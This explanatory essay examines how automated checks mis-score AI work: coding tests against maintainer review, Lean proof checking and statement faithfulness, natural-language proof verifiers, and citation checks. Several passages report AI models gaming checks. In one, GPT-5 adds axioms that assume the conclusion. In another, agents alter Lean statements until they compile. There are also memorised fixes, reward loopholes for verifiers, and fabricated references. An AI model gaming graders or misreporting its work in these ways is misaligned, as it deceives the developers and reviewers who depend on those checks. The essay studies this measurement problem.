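People still have to decide details such as how a program counts words. A program that splits text at spaces counts "well-known" as one word, and one that also splits at punctuation counts two, so a reply close to a word limit may pass one check and fail the other. IFEval has a strict and a loose version of its score. The loose version repeats each check after removing text such as the asterisks that mark bold, or an opening line like "Sure, here it is". This reduces false negatives but can produce false positives.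 For example, if a user wants the entire reply in quotation marks so that other software can read it, an extra opening line breaks the required format, but the loose check still accepts the reply.

These checks cover very little of what makes a reply good. The word "AI" repeated 401 times satisfies both of the example instructions.

### What tests miss in code

A test suite specifies what a program must do on a chosen set of inputs. It also specifies, often by accident, function names or the wording of error messages. It doesn't cover the program's behaviour on other inputs or anything that doesn't affect the result, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

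Most software projects have people review code before adopting it. A contributor submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for revisions. Comparing test results with these reviews gives an idea of how much the tests miss.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a small comparison of automatic tests and manual review in August 2025. Its *Research Update* describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none ready to merge.

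Four of the 15 had passed every test. One still got the core functionality wrong, which is a false positive in the strict sense. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. Some of the faults can also be detected without human judgement. Programs called linters check formatting automatically, but nobody had included formatting in the tests.

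In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives the description of a reported issue and the project's code from before the fix, but is not shown the tests used to check its change. The change passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others that already worked.

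The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people but not which ones. For the main analysis, METR sent them only changes that had passed the tests and counted the others as failures.

Maintainers can disagree with one another, and with decisions they made themselves a few years earlier. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by this figure:

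adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

Maintainers would merge 68% of the human changes, so if they would merge a model's changes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests. On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems on average, and that their average merge rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after.

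Dividing by 0.68 is exactly right only if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from just 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, though, test scores would exceed adjusted merge rates by about 16 points.

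Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. When METR counted every change rated above 80% of the way there as a success, the results were much the same, so small last-minute objections don't explain the gap. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests decide success, and about 8 minutes when maintainers do. METR found weaker evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and that difference mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

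The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects better instructions or feedback would fix many of the faults. The result therefore concerns how well a passing test score indicates the quality of a first draft, and it doesn't show a limit on what the models could do.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which METR categorized as a failure of core functionality, damage to other code, or code quality. Some rejections had no recorded reason. The last two rows of the table both fall under code quality.

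| Reason for rejecting a change that passed the tests | Kind of property | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't solve the reported problem, or has bugs | semantic | more tests of the requested behaviour |
| It breaks other code in the project | semantic | more tests of existing behaviour |
| It ignores the project's formatting rules | structural | a linter |
| It is verbose or hard to maintain | evaluative | a maintainer, or a judge with written criteria |

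Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among its passing changes. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems that earlier models had failed, but with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. More tests would have caught some of the earlier functional errors, but they would do little to identify working code that is unpleasant to maintain.

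### What tests wrongly reject

METR mostly examined code that had passed, so it mostly found tests that were too lenient, while OpenAI examined code that had failed and found many tests that were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other 362 problems in this way.

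In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem involved making a diagramming tool use the type information in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a solution with an equivalent function under another name failed immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human-written change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues. The benchmark described only one of them but kept the tests for all three, and models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

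Both flaws arise because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, but the benchmark uses them as a specification for every possible solution. OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024 by choosing 500 problems from a pool of 1,699, and the flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed every problem.

A test with a hidden requirement can also reward memory. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Training a model on such a problem would reward it for remembering the original fix, while equally good code would score zero.

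OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

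The best models' pass rate on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the latest score come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

In contrast, METR's own check found little wrongly rejected code. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid code for only one problem. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A change that fails a flawed test may still be wrong, and METR's maintainers were deciding whether to merge the code, which is a higher bar than whether it works. METR's sample was also small and not random. If the tests reject more good code than METR assumed, the true merge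 rates are somewhat higher and the 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

### Grading by a maintainer's criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's review into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task.

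The benchmark uses a different method for each property. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and the project's own commands check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. The grader checks a model's tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the model may change and by how much. A judge assesses readability and design by comparing the change with written instructions. When a correct solution uses different names from those in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to the solution before running them, which avoids rejections like the one over `get_annotation`.

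Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. In one task, a project wanted all its warnings to go through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user currently sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. A test of the current output can't detect this problem, and the maintainer marked it as a blocker.

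Task authors also test their own criteria by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and by checking whether a valid but unusual one fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they describe the figure as covering false positives in one place and all misclassifications in another.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, drawn from 55% more projects, and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a closely related part of the code, a thorough solution fixes it in both places.

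This looks like the flaw OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have worked out the requirement. A programmer can find a second copy of a bug by reading the surrounding code, but can't deduce from it that a new function must be called `get_annotation`. Reasonable maintainers will disagree about cases in between, so even a criterion for thoroughness that a program can check may rest on a judgement about what the user should have to spell out.

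Cognition's review of its tasks also suggests a reason METR's maintainers rejected so many human changes. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, and the reviews often found subtle faults in that code. One led to the discovery of a security vulnerability. Some of the 32% of human changes that METR's maintainers rejected may have had real defects. If so, treating every rejection as noise makes the adjusted merge rates too high.

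FrontierCode has results for much newer models than METR studied. At the October release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The stricter criteria also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 led the open-weight model Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and leads it by about 28 on version 2.0.

A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version's published figure averages this score over five runs and counts runs that looked up the solution online as zero. No solution can score above 1, so the share that clears every blocker must be at least as high as the average score. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes, since 65%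 of solutions could have cleared the blockers and earned 70% of the available weight on average.

The figures also can't be compared with METR's merge rates, because the tasks are harder and no maintainer reads each change. The maintainers write the criteria, but the scores then depend on how well the tests and the judge apply them.

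## Audits of proof checking

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step. A checked proof is still only as useful as the statement it proves. Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, so a judge has to decide whether each step follows.

### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, and a new proof can cite any theorem in it. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

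In Lean, the inequality from the one-page example looks like this:

```
theorem mean_inequality (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2
```

The first line introduces two real numbers and gives the names hx and hy to the assumptions that they are positive. The second line is the conclusion.

Every expression in Lean has a type; the number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it, called a proof term, is an expression of that type. The proof term for this inequality takes Mathlib's theorem that squares of real numbers are never negative and applies it to √x − √y. It then expands the square and replaces (√x)² with x. The theorem that justifies this replacement requires a proof that x is not negative, which hx supplies.

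Authors usually write short commands, and Lean builds the term from them. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each theorem in the term is given exactly what it requires. A term without hx would fail at the replacement step.

Suppose the author forgets a pair of brackets and writes the conclusion as `√(x * y) ≤ x + y / 2`. Lean divides before it adds, so the right-hand side is x plus half of y. For x = 2 and y = 8, the statement becomes 4 ≤ 6 instead of 4 ≤ 5. The new right-hand side exceeds the mean by x/2, so the statement is true and the kernel will accept a proof of it, even though it is weaker than the inequality the prompt asked for.

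Mistakes that make a statement too strong are easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that uses them is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it can't be proved. In training, a false statement only wastes the policy's attempts, whereas the policy can earn full reward for proving a statement that is too weak, even though it hasn't proved the intended theorem.

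The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). An older version of an independent checker had also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

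Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

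### Whether the statement is the right one

Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it means the same as the original. The kernel can't check this, because the original isn't part of its input.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited the five most widely used benchmarks for theorem proving in Lean. Its tools scanned about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings. A program confirmed 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement or by showing that the statement was vacuous. If each of the 398 concerned a different problem, about 4% of the problems would have a confirmed defect. The other findings are only suspicions, but some real defects, such as a missing assumption, are hard for a program to confirm.

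Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic. Subtracting natural numbers must give a natural number, so 3 minus 5 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. An author who forgets this can write a problem that is much easier than intended, or impossible. Correcting the faulty problems can therefore raise or lower a model's score.

Audits of published proofs have found fewer problems with the proofs themselves. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked all 635 proofs released by the developers of two theorem-proving models. The kernel accepted every one, although 11 also rely on Lean's compiler being correct. But when they automatically compared one benchmark's formal statements with the English originals, 15.2% did not match. A third system's "released proofs" were only the benchmark's statements with a placeholder in place of each proof.

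A formal proof can also faithfully state a lesser result than the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, this is true of the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with such code in OpenAI's October 2026 release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and a reader who knows Lean can see the difference.

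Some statements are harder to read. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has a proof, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove.

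These problems become more common when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation compiles if Lean can read it and all the types fit. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

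The system whose translations compiled most often was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted translations for only 57.7%. Three mathematical reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. A majority of the reviewers found real errors in 54 and considered the other 13 faithful. Counting those 13 as faithful, and correcting for the few unfaithful translations that the judges accepted, raises the share of statements with a faithful translation to about 61%.

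Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compilation, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that the judges rejected. The agent revised its code until it compiled, sometimes by changing the meaning of the statement. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. GPT-5 produced code that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises in a single attempt, while an agent that could retry with Lean's error messages reached 95.5%. A judge rated 45.1% of the single-attempt files faithful, compared with 51.2% of the retrying agent's files. The judge's ratings were not calibrated against experts, so the comparison between the two systems is more informative than either figure alone.

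Newer models make far fewer of these errors. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own. Zhang and colleagues had stronger models review its 54 rejections, and only 4 were classified as translation errors. One of the reviewing models was Claude Opus 5.5, which had produced half of the translations, but Lean also proved that some outputs with different grades were equivalent, so some of the grades were wrong. As translations improve, most of the remaining rejections are therefore the judge's mistakes.

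People don't fully agree about faithfulness either. In one sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. They disagreed, for example, over whether a property that Lean's types already guarantee counts as part of the statement. Lee and colleagues require two mathematicians to approve every statement in their dataset, and found this the slowest part of the work. Formalizing some exercises also changes what the solver has to do. One exercise asks for the order of each element in a 12-element group, but GPT-5's version already lists the orders, so the solver only has to confirm them.

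A model that controls the statement could also change it deliberately to get a proof accepted. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this on 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion that may or may not follow from them. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to turn the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion. In some runs they were told to prove the conclusion true and in others to prove it false, and at most one of these should be possible if the axioms match the premises.

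When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, the researchers found no sign of systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the requested answer. A judge found faithful translations in 95 of 124 compiled proofs that gave a wrong answer.

The results changed when the models had to set the axioms first and write the proof in a second step. Over 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms during the second step in 107 cases, and more than half of the additions assumed the conclusion. A program can catch this by comparing the two sets of axioms. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first step, so a comparison found nothing wrong. Judges can miss mistranslations too. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge didn't notice. The study therefore can't rule out subtler gaming, and it didn't test models trained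 against the kernel's verdict.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A developer can avoid translation by scoring the original text, but then a judge must decide whether the argument is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, which they call a verifier. Mathematical experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

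The verifier then learned by reinforcement to write a list of problems with a proof and give a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

provided the output had the right format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore got a reward of 0.5. But it could get the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. To prevent this, the experts also rated the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

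On held-out proofs, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained just as accurate. The higher rating is fairly weak evidence that the criticisms improved, because the meta-verifier supplied both the rating and part of the reward.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 76% of the model's reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment counts for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof is worthless, and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect.

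As the proofs improved, the experts had more trouble finding errors, so the researchers automated the labelling. The verifier checked each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported flaw. This works because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. The last two rounds of training used no human labels. For the hardest competition problems, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system had completed 16 rounds. Human experts gave its final proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 out of 120, compared with a top human score of 90.

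General-purpose models are less reliable judges, and most of them accept too many flawed proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 expert-labelled proofs that AI had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the flawed ones. When a rejection also had to include a correct explanation, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 55.1% of the flawed proofs, so some of its correct rejections came with wrong reasons.

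Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier and counted a proof as accepted only if the verifier accepted it in all eight separate passes. On 94 held-out proofs, this rule raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The harmonic mean of the two final figures is 82.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

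Both changes were small because the passes tended to make the same mistakes. If each pass had independently accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, all eight would have accepted only about 19% of them, and almost no flawed proofs. Asking a judge the same question again therefore adds much less information than an independent judgment would.

Even the improved verifier could give a poor training signal on hard problems. If 10 of a policy's 100 proofs were valid, then at the rates above the verifier would accept about 8 of them and 13 or 14 of the 90 flawed ones, so most of the rewards would go to flawed proofs. The researchers had chosen proofs that an earlier model judged inconsistently, so the verifier's error rate on typical proofs is probably lower.

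A judge can also learn what correct proofs tend to look like. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-line rule for judging a large collection of labelled proofs. The rule accepts a proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often got geometry wrong and the stronger ones tended to separate sections with hyphens.

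The researchers then trained a judge on the same collection. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions for each problem were wrong, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect the judge had mostly learned to be stricter about features such as missing justifications, without getting better at following the mathematics.

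Errors in human grading limit how accurate such a judge can be shown to be. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in their collection are 90.4% accurate, and one model already agreed with 87.7% of them. Partial credit makes agreement harder. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and had two experts grade each solution from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

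### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

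The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels, including con-leche, then accepted the exported proof. Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

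These checks establish that the proof is sound and that it proves the right statement, but they don't measure its length or clarity. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Its theorems are identical to the original's, and six kernels accepted it. A policy rewarded only for whether the kernel accepts a proof would get the same reward for either version.

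A developer who wanted shorter proofs could add a line count to the score, but that wouldn't necessarily make them clearer. Sernau's group also produced a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Poor formal code can do harm even when it is correct. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a badly executed effort to formalize the whole subject would probably cause lasting damage.

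Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof works. Rubinstein used several AI models to produce a 265-page draft guide within two days. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it fully proves, and lists what remains to be written up. A kernel cannot check whether such a guide helps its readers. People's choices, such as accepted answers on Math Stack Exchange, give some evidence about explanations, as a later section shows.

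The kernel's verdict doesn't settle who deserves credit for a proof either. A program can list every earlier theorem that the proof uses, but the list doesn't show who first realised those theorems would help, or how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their own results. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference is public, names its authors and must include a video in which one of them explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may still use AI.

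## Audits of citation and fact checking

Few claims in an ordinary document have a proof. Writers support many of the others by citing a source that readers can look up. A citation can be sound in one respect and faulty in another, so its validity consists of several properties.

| Property | Kind | What decides it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | structural | a lookup in a catalogue | nobody ever published the paper |
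| Its details are right | structural | comparison with the catalogue entry | the paper is real but has other authors |
| The quoted words appear in it | structural | a string match | the model made up the quotation |
| It supports the claim | semantic | a judge or a careful reader | the source reports a correlation and the claim says "causes" |
| It is reliable and well chosen | semantic and evaluative | an expert | a journal has retracted the paper |

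### Looking up the reference

Audits that look up citations can mistake real references for fabricated ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier version of the same preprint, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. The earlier version had taken the citations from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. İlter could trace 731 of the 939 failed citations to the papers' source files, and none of those 731 was fabricated. A new audit based on the source files found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

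Even with clean data, the lookup was poor at detecting fabrications. It found no match, or an identifier belonging to a different work, for 49 references, and only 5 of these were fabrications. The other 8 fabrications had titles close to real ones, so the software recorded them as partial matches. A checker that also rejected partial matches would have caught all 13, but it would have rejected 313 other references, about 3.5% of the total. Most of those were real papers or sources such as blog posts and theses. In training, such a checker would sometimes penalize a policy for citing a genuine but obscure source.

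Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct preprint number for the paper Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Checking only that the number exists would confirm this reference. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

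People don't always agree when they check references either. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers sorted the models' citations into five categories, such as verifiable, fabricated and too vague to trace. They chose the same category 80.9% of the time.

### How often models invent references

Models often invent references when they answer from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reported fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the prompts. If the 10.2% is a share of all prompts, about one in five of the references it gave were fabricated. Some models named real papers but got their details wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but gave the right authors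 less than half as often.

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested six models on suggesting references for gaps in scientific text. Depending on the model, between 39.5% and 81.9% of the suggestions matched a real work. The researchers then checked samples of the unmatched titles from two models. For GPT-5.1, 79% of the sampled titles were invented or were inaccurate titles of real works. Since 29.5% of its references had no match, about 23% of all its references had one of these two faults.

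Access to search helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links cited by ten systems with web search. Between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though some may be real pages that nobody archived. The highest rate came from a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report. It gave about 113 links per question.

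Links that don't open are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests links, the share that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. Most of the unclassified links that the researchers sampled worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

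Invented references also reach published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some titles had no match even before language models were common, so they counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. In August 2025, invented references made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

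Topaz and colleagues report much lower figures in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. In 2023, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. This is about 40 times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues counted only references that their system individually identified as fabricated, and the system's 91% precision doesn't measure how many it missed. Zhao and colleagues counted every unexplained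 rise in unmatched titles, so their estimate would also rise if papers increasingly cited material that databases don't cover. Both groups found that the problem grew quickly.

Existing reviews catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them pass moderation at arXiv, a preprint server. When they followed preprints from another server to journal publication, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions.

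### Whether the source supports the claim

GopherCite, which DeepMind described in 2022, was an early system that made quotations reliable. It answered each question with a passage from a web page, and software restricted its output to words on that page. DeepMind trained it on people's preferences. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% on questions that needed longer explanations.

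Current research agents usually paraphrase a source and link to the page, so a string match can check only the quotations they include. Rao and colleagues describe made-up quotations but do not measure how common they are. A quotation can also match its source exactly and still mislead, as when "the drug shortens recovery" is taken from the sentence "There is no evidence that the drug shortens recovery".

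*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the stated facts. When the agents searched more, accuracy fell further while the share of working and relevant links stayed stable, so a developer who checked only links would miss the decline.

Checking whether a cited passage supports a sentence takes judgment, and model judges often disagree with people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of support with those of human assessors, on a three-level scale. The ratings matched in 56% of cases when the assessors worked from scratch and in 72% when they edited GPT-4o's ratings, though seeing a rating first probably influenced them. When another person reviewed disagreements without knowing who had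 given which rating, that person agreed with GPT-4o more than with the original assessor, so the people were not clearly the better judges.

The judge's instructions can also allow a citation to earn full credit when it supports only part of a statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, has its judge label a cited passage "relevant" if it supports some key points of the statement and "irrelevant" if the two are almost unrelated.

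### Precision and recall for citations

The ALCE benchmark, which researchers at Princeton published in 2023, popularized two measures of how well citations support a whole answer. In the simple case where each claim has at most one citation, they are

citation precision = supporting citations / all citations

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / all claims that need one

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them have citations, and six of those citations support their claim. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.6. To check whether a citation supports its claim, ALCE used a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Newer evaluations mostly use general language models as judges, and these also decide which sentences need a citation. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* require a citation for facts, numbers and comparisons but not for transitions.

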